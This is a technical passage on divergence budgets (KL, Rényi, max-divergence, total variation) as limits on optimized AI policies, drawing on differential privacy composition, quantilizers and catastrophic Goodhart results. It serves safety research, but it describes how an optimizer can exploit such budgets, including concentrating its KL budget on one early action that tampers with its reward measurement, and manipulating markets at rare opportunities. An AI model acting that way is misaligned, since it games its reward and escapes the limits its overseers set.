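Let p be the probability of the disaster under the reference policy and q its probability under the optimized policy. Post-processing never increases a divergence, so the budget also limits the divergence between the two policies when we record only whether the disaster happened, and this puts an upper limit on q. If the system's actions determine whether the disaster happens, a policy can reach that limit by multiplying the probability of every disastrous action by q/p and the probability of every other action by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

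For max-divergence, the limit is q = e × p, or 2.7 in a million. For KL divergence, q has to satisfy

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 1.

At q = 0.0951, the disaster's log-ratio is ln 95,100, or 11.46 nats. Multiplying this by 0.0951 gives a contribution of 1.09 nats. The other outcomes have become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.09 nats, so the total is 1 nat. The total is far below the disaster's log-ratio because that log-ratio is weighted by the disaster's probability.

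Even if the KL budget is cut to 0.1 nat, the probability of disaster can still reach 1.2 percent (the disaster contributes 0.0119 × 9.38 = 0.112 nat, and the other outcomes subtract 0.012). Holding it to 2.7 in a million would require a KL budget of about one-millionth of a nat. A safer reference policy doesn't help much either. If it caused the disaster once in a billion times, a 1-nat KL budget would still allow a probability of 5.9 percent, whereas the limit under max-divergence would fall a thousandfold.

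Rényi divergences fill the gap between these two measures. For an order α above 1, the definition is

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ π(a)^α π₀(a)^(1−α).

*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) lists two special cases of the Rényi divergence D_α, which approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1 and max-divergence, the worst case, as α grows without limit. At order 2, D_α is the logarithm of the average ratio π/π₀ over the optimized policy's actions. Because it averages the ratio, while KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm, a few huge ratios affect it much more than they affect KL divergence.

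With 1 nat at order 2, q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p) can be at most e. Dropping the second term gives a quick bound, q ≤ √(ep), or 0.16 percent. Keeping it gives the exact limit, 0.13 percent. For any order and a budget of B nats, the quick bound is

q ≤ (e^B · p)^(1 − 1/α),

which at order 10 is about 10 in a million. Units need care here, because the 2019 paper divides the usual definition by α. A budget of 1 in its units is 2 nats at order 2, which raises the quick bound to 0.27 percent.

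The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average ratio minus 1, so the Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). A Rényi divergence of 1 nat corresponds to a χ² of 1.72, with the same limit of 0.13 percent.

Statisticians use Rényi bounds to find out how wrong a model could be about rare events. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) developed such bounds because earlier ones suited ordinary probabilities rather than rare events. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) describes the bound from infinite order as "much cruder" than the one from the best finite order. This is consistent with the figures above because statisticians start with two given models and calculate the divergence between them, whereas a designer sets the budget first. The divergence of infinite order, or max-divergence, is never smaller than the others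 and may be infinite, so it gives statisticians a weak bound. For a designer, 1 nat of max-divergence rules out more policies than 1 nat of any other order.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a budget of c allows an event's probability to rise from p under the reference policy to q = p + c. With c = 0.1, the probability of disaster can reach 10 percent, however unlikely disaster is under the reference policy.

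### Why privacy uses the worst case and machine learning the average

Suppose a curator's mechanism had the same probabilities, so that some output appears 9.5 percent of the time if Mr. X's record is in the database and one time in a million if it isn't. The average privacy loss is only 1 nat, but anyone who sees that output has evidence of about 95,000 to 1 that his record is there. The average loss can be low, whether taken over outputs or over people, and still leave him exposed. The curator owes the guarantee to each person, so it has to cover every output and every pair of neighbouring datasets. For a count with Laplace noise, one short formula covers all cases.

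The developer of a language model has no such formula. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number of possible token sequences in its tests at more than 10^2000, too many for anyone to check the log-ratio of each. Estimating KL divergence is much easier. The developer samples responses from the optimized policy, calculates each one's probability under both policies, and averages the log-ratios. Training can also optimize a KL penalty directly. The best policy under such a penalty has a simple formula, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) builds on it.

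Sampling cannot certify a cap on the largest log-ratio between an optimized policy and its reference policy. Suppose the optimized policy takes one action once in 100,000 times, and the reference policy takes it once in a million. The log-ratio is 2.3, well over a 1-nat cap, but testers who draw 10,000 actions from the optimized policy have a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. For any number of samples, some violations would be too rare to be likely to show up. Missing this action hardly affects an estimate of KL divergence, because the action contributes only about 0.00002 nats.

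Estimates of KL divergence can also be wrong if a rare response has an enormous log-ratio. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that copies the chat model Llama 2 in 99 percent of cases and otherwise produces one particular text, to which Llama 2 gives a probability of about e^−1340. The policy's KL divergence from Llama 2 is 13.35 nats. A tester who sampled 100 responses from the policy would miss the text 37 percent of the time, and in those cases would conclude that the divergence was about zero.

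### What δ allows

Most deployed privacy systems relax the worst case slightly by using a positive δ. Applied to the disaster, an (ε, δ) guarantee becomes

q ≤ e^ε · p + δ.

Sarwate and colleagues give 10^−8 to 10^−5 as the range of δ for many datasets. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, the probability of the disaster can reach 12.7 in a million, and δ accounts for 10 of those. If society would tolerate a probability of at most one in a billion, even a δ of 10^−8 is ten times that limit. δ also applies when p is zero, so the optimized policy could cause a disaster that the reference policy never causes.

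In privacy, the number of people in the database gives a scale for judging δ. Sarwate and colleagues note that publishing one of n records at random has a δ of 1/n, but it exposes only one person. With a million records and a δ of 10^−8, such failures would expose 0.01 people on average. A disaster that affects everyone provides no such scale, because a single failure causes the entire loss.

Unlike a curator's random noise, an optimizer can also exploit δ. It gains most by using all of δ to make the outcome with the highest proxy reward more likely. Cohen and colleagues prove this for total variation distance, which is the value of δ when ε is zero. Their Theorem 2 concerns the policy with the highest expected proxy reward among those within a fixed total variation distance of the reference policy. This policy takes an action more often than the reference policy does only if that action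 is optimal for the proxy reward.

This happens because moving 1 percent of the probability uses the same amount of the budget whichever action receives it. Suppose a trading system's reference policy makes routine trades 60 percent of the time, better trades almost 40 percent of the time and manipulative trades one time in a million. The proxy reward is 0.5 for routine trades, 0.6 for better ones and 1 for manipulative ones. Even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy, an optimizer with a total variation budget of 0.1 moves 10 percentage points from routine trades to manipulative ones and leaves the share of better trades unchanged.

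Cohen and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is the better choice because an outcome that is impossible under the reference policy remains impossible under any policy within a finite KL budget. The advantage can be small for an outcome that is merely very unlikely. In the one-in-a-million example, a KL budget of 1 nat lets the outcome's probability rise to 9.5 percent, while a total variation budget of 0.1 lets it rise to 10 percent.

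### Heavy-tailed errors

In the disaster example, the size of the harm is fixed and the question is how likely it can become. Kwa and colleagues instead study a proxy reward that can be wrong by any amount, with larger errors being rarer. They write the proxy reward as U = X + V, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, the tail is heavy if this probability falls as 1/x³ and light if it falls as e^−x.

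By Theorem 1, if the reference distribution is heavy-tailed, some other distribution has an average as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference as small as you like. The proof is to raise the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, where c can be any positive constant. The added probability is about c/t and falls on values above t, so the average rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/Pr[exceeding t]), which goes to zero as t grows because the tail is heavy.

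Suppose the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so its average is 1.5. Raising the probability of exceeding a million from 10^−18 to 1 in 10,000 adds about 150 to the average and requires a KL divergence of 0.003 nats from the reference policy. Raising the probability of exceeding a billion to 1 in 10 million adds the same amount and requires 0.000005 nats. If the probability of exceeding x were e^−x instead, raising the average by even 100 would require at least 95 nats.

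Under Theorem 2, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average of any light-tailed distribution, and the possible gain shrinks to zero along with the divergence. The ceiling of σ√(2K) that Aouad and colleagues derive for normal rewards is one instance.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. Its proof reweights whole responses according to their proxy reward alone, then constructs a policy that samples from the reweighted distribution token by token. By the chain rule, the divergence over the whole response can be kept below any chosen value. The construction works because, in RLHF, the current text and the next token fully determine the new text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

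When true utility is light-tailed but the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, these theorems together imply what Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". Policies exist with arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, and true utility no better than the reference policy's. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, as true utility stays close to its starting level. But if the harms themselves are heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 applies to them too, and average harm can grow without limit even as the KL divergence approaches zero.

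Stricter divergences prevent unlimited gains under weaker conditions. In the 1/x³ example, a 1-nat cap on max-divergence holds the average to at most 2.1, and a 1-nat cap at order 2 holds it below 2.7. In general, a cap on max-divergence requires only a finite average, a chi-squared budget also requires a finite variance, and a KL budget requires a light tail.

### When a KL budget works

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result in Theorem 4. If the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. The last step of the proof appears to assume its conclusion, but independence gives a direct argument. The optimal policy reweights responses in proportion to exp(U/η) = exp(X/η) · exp(V/η), where X is the error and V is the true utility. Since X and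 V are independent, the policy favours high true utility exactly as it would without the error. If both are normal with standard deviation 1, the optimal policy at a KL divergence of 1 nat raises true utility by 1 and error by 1.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has an average of zero at every level of true utility, but it varies only when true utility is between −1 and 1, where its standard deviation is 2. The highest proxy rewards then nearly all come from mediocre responses with lucky errors. If an agent accepts only responses above a proxy threshold and the threshold keeps rising, average true utility stops improving. (The paper gives its limit as 0. By our calculation it is 1, but in neither case does it keep growing.)

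The agent in that example is a quantilizer whose fraction q shrinks as the threshold rises. Theorem 5 shows that average true utility returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises if the error is independent of true utility and its tail is both heavy enough and sufficiently heavier than that of true utility. Theorem 6 gives the opposite result for independent errors with very light tails. So a cap on max-divergence limits the harm at any given q, but it doesn't ensure that a smaller q increases true utility.

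Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies with low divergence exist, but note that training might not find them. They consider it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. The reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, and strictly speaking, a model with a limited text length cannot have heavy-tailed rewards because its set of inputs is finite. They think overoptimization in earlier experiments came from errors that depended on true utility. They also use a toy model to argue that a fixed KL cap may leave little true utility, because an optimizer can often gain more proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than it loses by letting ordinary answers get worse.

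A bounded reward prevents the failure in Theorem 1, since no rare response can then have an enormous score. However, bounding can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range. The clipped reward doesn't reflect the full size of very large gains or losses, which do occur in financial markets.

A bounded reward does not prevent the one-in-a-million disaster either. Suppose the disaster has a proxy reward of 1 and everything else has 0. A KL-penalized policy with a KL divergence of 1 nat from the base policy causes the disaster 9.5 percent of the time, at a penalty coefficient η of about 0.086. If the designers instead fix η at 1, no log-ratio can exceed R/η, so the probability of disaster is at most about 2.7 in a million. Some developers adjust η during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which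 gives up this worst-case guarantee.

The guarantee reduces performance somewhat. If proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the policy with η = 1 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.58, while a quantilizer whose log-ratio is capped at 1 raises it to 0.82.

### Chi-squared budgets

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

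(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

where both standard deviations are those under the reference policy.

When both rewards are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the proxy minus r times the true reward has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Applying this bound to that difference and rearranging gives the theorem. The same inequality gives the figure for the disaster. A variable that equals 1 if the disaster happens and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so a χ² of 1.72 can raise the disaster's probability by at most 0.0013.

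For example, when r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a rise of 0.9 standard deviations in the proxy reward guarantees a rise of at least 0.375 standard deviations in the true reward. If the proxy rises by less than 0.6, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement is possible, and they show that such a guarantee is hard to give in general.

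The theorem measures χ² divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, giving less weight to later steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting action probabilities alone generally can't guarantee an improvement, because small changes in action can lead to very different states over time. For a chatbot that answers one prompt, limiting action probabilities is equivalent to limiting occupancy measures. Switching to occupancy measures doesn't fix the problem with KL divergence, however, since Kwa and colleagues point out that their results also apply to KL divergence between occupancy measures.

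Chi-squared divergence is stricter because it weights each action by its probability ratio, while KL divergence uses only the logarithm of that ratio. When the disaster happens 9.5 percent of the time, its ratio is 95,000 and the logarithm is 11.5. The resulting χ² is about 9,000, which far exceeds the budget of 1.72.

This sensitivity also makes χ² harder to estimate. A policy that causes the disaster 0.13 percent of the time has a χ² of 1.72, nearly all of it from the disaster. A sample of 1,000 actions has a 27 percent chance of missing the disaster, which would put the estimate of χ² near zero. Occupancy measures also have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and use its output as an approximation. In their experiments, chi-squared penalties usually performed at least as well as KL penalties.

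Estimating r raises a similar problem. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that it omits a one-in-a-million disaster that lowers the true reward by 1,000 times the standard deviation of ordinary rewards. The disaster adds as much variance as all other outcomes combined, so the correlation is 0.71. But 10,000 samples from the reference policy would miss the disaster 99 percent of the time and show a perfect correlation, for which the theorem requires no penalty.

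### Hard caps and their cost

A hard cap on π/π₀ doesn't require these estimates if the designers build it into how the system chooses actions. For example, the system can draw three actions from the reference policy and take the one with the highest proxy reward. No action becomes more than three times as likely, because it has only three chances to be drawn, so the probability of the disaster stays below 3 in a million. This takes three times as much computation, and the system must be able to compare the actions before taking any of them.

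The table compares the budgets when proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviation σ. The last column gives the condition on the proxy reward's distribution that keeps the gain finite in general. The largest disaster and the largest gain usually come from different policies.

| Budget | Disaster can reach | Largest gain in proxy reward | Gain is finite if rewards have |
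|---|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence, 1 nat | 2.7 in a million | 1.02σ | A finite average |
| Rényi order 2, 1 nat (χ² of 1.72) | 0.13% | 1.16σ | A finite variance |
| KL divergence, 1 nat | 9.5% | 1.41σ | A light tail |
| KL divergence, 0.1 nat | 1.2% | 0.45σ | A light tail |
| Total variation, 0.1 | 10% | No limit | An upper limit |

Moving from 1 nat of KL divergence to 1 nat of max-divergence gives up about 28 percent of the possible gain. Cutting the KL budget to 0.1 nat instead gives up more of the gain and still allows the disaster 1.2 percent of the time. Matching the max-divergence cap's limit on the disaster would require a KL budget of one-millionth of a nat, which would allow a gain of only 0.0014σ. By comparison, drawing three actions and taking the best gains 0.85σ.

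Normally distributed rewards make the hard cap look better than it is, because most of the gain comes from actions that the reference policy already takes fairly often. If the reference policy makes an exceptionally good trade one time in a million, a 1-nat cap limits that trade to about 2.7 times in a million, while a 1-nat KL budget would let the system make it 9.5 percent of the time.

Worst-case reasoning can also be costly when developers apply it to the reward instead of the policy. One defence against errors in the proxy is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. Hahami and colleagues show that the average and the minimum are opposite ends of a single formula,

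−β · ln(average of e^(−score/β)),

which approaches the average when β is large and the minimum when β is small. If eight models score a response at 1 and two score it at 0, the average is 0.8 and the minimum is 0, and the formula gives 0.70 at β = 1. The minimum ignores every score except the lowest. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it did worse than the average when the models were few or tended to make the same mistakes.

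## Theorems on many steps: which composition results carry over

Limits on an AI system's individual decisions restrain it over a long run only if they combine into a useful total. Basic composition, which adds the limits up, carries over from differential privacy unchanged. Advanced composition, whose total grows with the square root of the number of steps, carries over only to policies whose log-ratios are bounded below as well as above. Quantilizers' log-ratios have no lower bound, so applying advanced composition to them gives a total that is far too small.

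### Why privacy losses cancel

Dwork (2022), in *Differential privacy*, explains that the square-root saving arises because privacy loss can be negative. Some answers make it look less likely that Mr. X is in the database, and over many answers these partly offset the ones that make it look more likely.

The same thing happens to a policy whose log-ratios have limits on both sides. Suppose each log-ratio must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Probabilities sum to 1, so a policy that makes some actions more likely must make others less likely, and here it can't lower any of them by more than about 10 percent. The average log-ratio is largest when the policy takes some group of actions 52.5 percent of the time and the reference policy takes them 47.5 percent of the time. The log-ratio is then 0.1 on 52.5 percent of the policy's decisions and −0.1 on the rest, which averages only 0.005. If the limits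 are −ε and ε, the average is at most about ε²/2 for small ε.

Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2020), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, describe the running total as a random walk with steps of +ε and −ε. In this example, the total after 100 decisions averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, far below the maximum of 10. The advanced composition bound therefore has one term for the average, which is tiny for each step, and another for chance deviations above it, which grows with the square root of the number of steps. Dwork notes that later work halved the term for the average.

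Steinke notes that the lower limit in privacy comes from the symmetry of the neighbour relation. An optimization budget compares two policies in only one order, so it has a lower limit only if the designers add one or the form of the policy implies one.

### Quantilizers get no discount

If a quantilizer's cut-off falls between two actions, every action it takes is 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. The log-ratio is then ln(1/q) for each of these actions, so its average equals its maximum, and no negative values offset the positive ones.

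With q = 0.9, the log-ratio of each action is 0.105. Over 100 decisions the total is 10.5 nats, so the quantilizer can make a sequence of actions about 37,600 times as likely. Applying advanced composition with δ at one in a million would give a total of 6.7 nats, or a factor of about 820.

We can prove that the smaller figure is wrong by considering the set S of all sequences that the quantilizer might take. Whatever has happened so far, the reference policy picks one of the allowed actions with probability 0.9. It therefore stays within S for all 100 decisions with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 37,600. If the total of 6.7 nats were valid, the quantilizer would stay within S with probability at most

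820 × (1/37,600) + 0.000001 ≈ 0.022.

But the quantilizer always stays within S, so the true probability is 1.

Choosing a larger δ hardly helps. The same test shows that any valid total for k decisions must be at least k ln(1/q) + ln(1 − δ), so even a δ of 0.5 would lower this minimum by only 0.69 nats.

Some sequences in S may be harmful, though S isn't harmful in itself. Suppose some of them cause a market crash, and the reference policy produces one of these once in a million runs. The quantilizer then causes a crash in 3.8 percent of runs, while the mistaken calculation would put the limit on the crash rate below 0.1 percent.

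Some policies without a lower limit do better than this. A system that draws three actions from the reference policy and takes the best has a maximum log-ratio of ln 3, or 1.10, but with many possible actions its average is about 0.43. Over 100 decisions the total is usually near 43 nats, compared with a maximum of 110. That is smaller by a constant factor, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

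### KL-penalized policies and bounded range

A KL-penalized policy with a bounded reward does have log-ratios with limits on both sides, so the square-root saving returns. It even does better than advanced composition suggests. In any given situation, the log-ratio of action a is

r(a)/η − ln Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Z is the same for every action, so if rewards lie between 0 and R, no two actions can have log-ratios more than R/η apart.

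Privacy researchers call this property bounded range. Durfee and Rogers introduced it in earlier work on the exponential mechanism, the privacy method that a KL-penalized policy resembles. A mechanism has a bounded range of ε if, for each pair of neighbouring datasets, all its privacy losses lie between t − ε and t, for some t between 0 and ε. A limit of ε in each direction allows an interval twice as wide, 2ε.

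Dong and colleagues prove that k steps with a bounded range of ε satisfy (ε_total, δ)-differential privacy with

ε_total = k(x − 1 − ln x) + ε√(k ln(1/δ)/2), where x = ε/(1 − e^−ε).

The first term is the allowance for the average, which is about kε²/8 when ε is small. The second is half the corresponding term in advanced composition. The argument uses only the width of the interval at each step, so it applies to an optimized policy and a reference policy as well as to two neighbouring datasets.

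The table compares three kinds of policy over 100 decisions, with δ set to one in a million in the bounds that use it. Each policy has a maximum log-ratio of 0.105 per decision. For the KL-penalized policy, this means setting η to about 9.5 times the range of the reward.

| Policy | Average total log-ratio | Bound on the total | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.9 | 10.5 nats | 10.5 nats | 37,600 |
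| Any policy with log-ratios between −0.105 and 0.105 | At most 0.55 nats | 6.7 nats | 820 |
| KL-penalized policy with R/η = 0.105 | At most 0.14 nats | 2.9 nats | 18 |

However, the KL-penalized policy in the table also optimizes much less. If proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the quantilizer gains 0.05 per decision and the KL-penalized policy gains less than 0.01. A fairer comparison gives both the same total of 10.5 nats. Over 100 decisions, the quantilizer then gains 5.0 and the KL-penalized policy gains 2.9. Over 10,000 decisions, the quantilizer gains 5.3 and the KL-penalized policy gains 29. By our calculation, the KL-penalized policy overtakes the quantilizer after about 330 decisions.

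The saving applies only to the bound on the total log-ratio. KL divergence adds up in full under the chain rule, so 100 identical decisions have 100 times the KL divergence of one. The square-root growth therefore eventually ends. With R/η at 0.105, the allowance for the average overtakes the allowance for bad luck after about 40,000 decisions, and the total then grows roughly in proportion to their number. The total at that point is already about 110 nats, which is too large to protect against anything.

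The bound above has a more serious limitation for systems that plan ahead. The range of R/η assumes that the policy weights each action by its immediate reward. A policy trained to maximize total reward over 1,000 decisions also takes into account the later rewards an action may lead to, so the values of two actions can differ by as much as 1,000R. The range for a single decision can then be 1,000 times as wide, and the bound no longer gives a useful total.

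### Spending the whole budget on one decision

Suppose a trading system makes 1,000 decisions with an average KL divergence of only 0.01 nats from the reference policy. The total is 10 nats, and the chain rule doesn't require the system to spread it evenly. If the system matches the reference policy on 999 decisions and uses all 10 nats on the other one, it can make certain an action that the reference policy would take once in 22,000 times (e^10 is about 22,000). Or it could instead raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to 76 percent.

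A KL penalty can encourage this. Say the system usually earns a reward of 0.5 per decision, but one early action would let it tamper with the measurement and earn 1 on every later decision. The action would add about 500 to the total reward. If the reference policy takes it once in 22,000 times, making it certain adds 10 nats of KL divergence, and with η = 10 the penalty is only 100. A system that plans ahead would almost always take the action, then imitate the reference policy for the rest of the run.

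An optimizer could use up its whole budget on one decision, just as an analyst could use up a privacy budget on one very accurate answer. Both guarantees would still hold, because each covers the total however it is divided. A small average departure from the reference policy therefore doesn't show that every decision stays close to it. Decisions also differ much more in importance than the average suggests, and an optimizer gains most by using its budget where the stakes are highest.

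Designers could cap each decision as well as the total, but the choice of divergence matters here too. A KL cap of 0.01 nats per decision lets the probability of the 1-in-22,000 action rise to 0.3 percent. That may be acceptable if the opportunity comes up once. If it comes up at all 1,000 decisions, the system can take the action at least once in about 95 percent of runs, compared with 4.4 percent for the reference policy. A max-divergence cap of 0.01 nats per decision would limit this to 4.5 percent. Any such cap also keeps the system from departing much from the reference policy, even when a large departure would do a lot of good.

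### Budgets chosen along the way

The composition theorems so far assume that the cap for each step is fixed in advance. But a system that can decide when to spend its budget will choose each cap after seeing what has happened, so the theorems may not hold for it. Privacy researchers study the same problem because analysts often decide how accurate the next answer should be after seeing the last one.

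In *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016), Rogers and colleagues prove that basic composition still works when an adversary chooses each ε and δ based on earlier results, so a privacy filter only has to add up the parameters. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for checking the privacy of programs, notes that this flexibility does not weaken the bound under basic composition but makes the constants slightly worse under advanced composition.

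The basic filter carries over to quantilizers. Log-ratios add up along any history, and each is at most the cap that applied at that step. If the caps along every possible history add up to at most B, no history becomes more than e^B times as likely as under the reference policy, however the optimizer chose the caps. With B = ln 10, for example, a quantilizer could use q = 0.1 once, or q = 0.5 three times and then q = 0.8. After that it has to imitate the reference policy. Imitation uses none of the budget, so an AI system can keep acting after its budget runs out, while a curator has to stop answering.

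Having only one pair of policies to compare is an advantage here, because the filter can count the actual log-ratio of each action instead of its cap, and restore budget when the log-ratio is negative. Before each decision, it only has to check that no available action would push the running total above B. This would be much harder for a curator, because the same answer has a different privacy loss for each pair of neighbouring datasets.

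KL budgets need more care because the chain rule averages over histories, so a large departure from the reference policy adds little to the total if it happens in few of them. Suppose that in 1 percent of runs, through no action of its own, the trading system gets a chance to manipulate the market. If it uses 10 nats whenever this happens and imitates the reference policy otherwise, its overall KL divergence is only 0.1 nats. It would meet an average budget of 0.1 nats even though, at every chance, it takes an action that the reference policy would take about once in 22,000 times. A filter that keeps a separate total along each history would prevent this, provided the total doesn't restart with each episode.

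Bounds that rely on cancellation get worse when the optimizer is free to choose at each step, even if ε stays fixed. Dong and colleagues show this for mechanisms with bounded range, where an adversary picks t at each step. A larger t makes the steps up longer but less likely. The adversary does better by choosing long steps when the running total has fallen behind and short, likely ones when it is ahead. They prove that, for almost every total budget, an adversary who adapts in this way causes strictly more privacy loss than one who commits in advance, though they think the gap is small.

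For a KL-penalized policy, t is large in situations where the reference policy seldom takes high-reward actions and small where it usually does. An optimizer that can influence which situations it meets can therefore influence t. The bounded-range formula above already allows for this, so the table's figure of 2.9 nats does not change.

### Exact accounting and its limits

Filters that track a single number for each step waste some of the budget. In *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) study the "natural filter", which keeps the full probability distribution of each step's privacy loss, combines these distributions exactly, and allows the next step if the result fits the budget. They call a filter free if letting the analyst choose each step adaptively adds nothing to the total loss, and they prove that the natural filter is not free in general.

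An example of our own shows why. The budget has ε = 0.5 and δ = 3.1 percent, so no event may exceed e^0.5 times its reference probability by more than 3.1 percentage points. At the first decision, the log-ratio is 0.5 or −0.5. At the second, the system can either make a small change, with a log-ratio of 0.1 or −0.1, or take a 3.1 percent chance of doing something the reference policy never does. Either plan uses exactly the whole budget if the system commits to it in advance. But if the system waits for the first result, it can make the small change when the first log-ratio is 0.5 and take the 3.1 percent chance when it is −0.5. The excess is then 4.3 percentage points, yet the filter would approve both branches because each matches a plan that fits the budget.

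These results apply directly to optimization budgets. Regehr and colleagues fix an arbitrary pair of datasets throughout and note that the neighbour relation plays no part in their work. They show that the natural filter is free for every possible budget if any two steps, or combinations of steps, can be ranked by how much they reveal. Apart from some degenerate cases, this condition is also necessary. Any two steps that satisfy pure differential privacy can be ranked, but combinations of them sometimes cannot, so for some budgets the filter fails once there are three steps.

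Quantilizers pass this test because they differ only in the number ln(1/q), and a series of quantilized decisions has the same form with the numbers added. By the theorem from Regehr and colleagues, exact accounting is therefore safe for them, although it gives the same total as simple addition. KL-penalized policies generally fail the test, because one may have a small chance of a large log-ratio while another has a large chance of a small one.

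Regehr and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the natural filter can fail. When the budget's ε is at least some fixed size, the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows at most like log k · log(1/δ). But this result assumes symmetric losses, meaning that swapping the two datasets doesn't change how easily an observer can tell them apart. A policy and its reference usually aren't symmetric. The quantilizer is an extreme case, because its log-ratio is always ln(1/q) but is sometimes infinite after it is swapped with the reference policy.

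A safer option is to budget a Rényi divergence. Regehr and colleagues explain that a filter can add up Rényi divergences of a fixed order without loosening the bound, even when each step's budget depends on earlier results. The filter also works without a lower limit on the log-ratio, because it counts the divergence directly instead of inferring it from a cap. A quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/q) at every order, so its bound is again no tighter than the sum of its log-ratio caps. A KL-penalized policy with a bounded range of ε has a divergence of at most αε²/8 per decision at order α, which we derived from the standard inequality behind the bounded-range formula. For the KL-penalized policy in the table, this adds up to at most 1.4 nats over 100 decisions at order 10. A disaster with a reference probability of one in a million then stays below about 14 in a million, even if the system changes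 η between decisions, provided the filter keeps the total within 1.4 nats.

The best filter Regehr and colleagues know of for (ε, δ) guarantees comes from Whitehouse and colleagues' work on fully adaptive composition, in which the analyst chooses both the questions and their privacy parameters along the way. The filter converts each guarantee into a form of Rényi divergence before adding. Its total grows at the same rate as under advanced composition, but the conversion makes the constants worse. The conversion also turns a cap of ε into a term of order ε², which is justified only if the log-ratio is bounded on both sides. A quantilizer's cap is one-sided, so if designers used it in this filter, the total would again be too small.

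### When hidden costs add up

The quantilizer's factor of 37,600 applies to harm that depends on a whole sequence of actions, but many hidden costs depend only on individual actions. Suppose the reference policy's trades have hidden costs of £100 each on average, and one trade doesn't affect the circumstances of the next. A quantilizer with q = 0.9 raises the average to at most £111. Over 100 trades, its expected cost is at most about £11,100, compared with £10,000 for the reference policy. The ratio is at most about 1.11 for any number of trades.

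Taylor considered this case of independent decisions with costs that add up. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, extended quantilization to Markov decision processes, in which actions affect what happens later. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Each state has a known reward and, in Kosoy's version, an unknown penalty that is never negative. The central assumption is that penalties, like rewards, add up over the states the agent visits, with later visits counting for less.

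Under this assumption, the number of times each policy visits each state is all that matters. Let Z_π(s) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state s. Kosoy's agent chooses the policy that maximizes

expected reward − m × (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_π₀(s) over all states),

where m is the price of departing from the reference policy. The largest ratio appears because the designers don't know where the penalty lies. In the worst case, it all falls on the state whose share has increased most. The ratio compares states and not histories, so it doesn't automatically multiply at every step as it does for a sequence of quantilized actions.

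*Computing an exact quantilal policy* shows how to find the best policy with a linear program. The unknowns are the shares of discounted time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. The constraints require that the shares sum to 1, that they are consistent with how actions lead from state to state, and that the agent enters only states the reference policy reaches. Each of those states adds one linear inequality that accounts for its ratio. Solving the program takes time polynomial in the size of the problem.

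This approach can cover harm that depends on a sequence only if the states record the sequence. If a crash depends on the last 100 choices between two actions, the program may need 2^100 states, or about 10^30. The designers also need to know the probabilities of moving between states. The post-processing argument for a cap on whole histories doesn't require these probabilities, because it holds however the world responds.

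Discounting creates another gap. Suppose each step counts for 1 percent less than the one before, and the reference policy's only risk of a crash comes at the first step. An agent that delays the crash to the thousandth step can make it almost 23,000 times as likely without increasing the crash state's share of discounted time. Kosoy's guarantee still holds, because in the model a crash at the thousandth step is about 1/23,000 as bad as one at the first.

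## Threat models compared: a trusted curator against a constrained optimizer

To enforce a cap on the total log-ratio, someone must compute each log-ratio, add them up and intervene when the total reaches the limit. In differential privacy, the curator does this to guard against the analyst, who has no part in it. An AI system that sampled its own actions and tracked its own total would be both curator and analyst, so the composition theorems would protect people only if the system tracked the total correctly.

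### What the curator does and what the analyst may do

Dwork and Roth assume a curator who is "trusted and trustworthy", and the analyst sees only the answers that this curator publishes.

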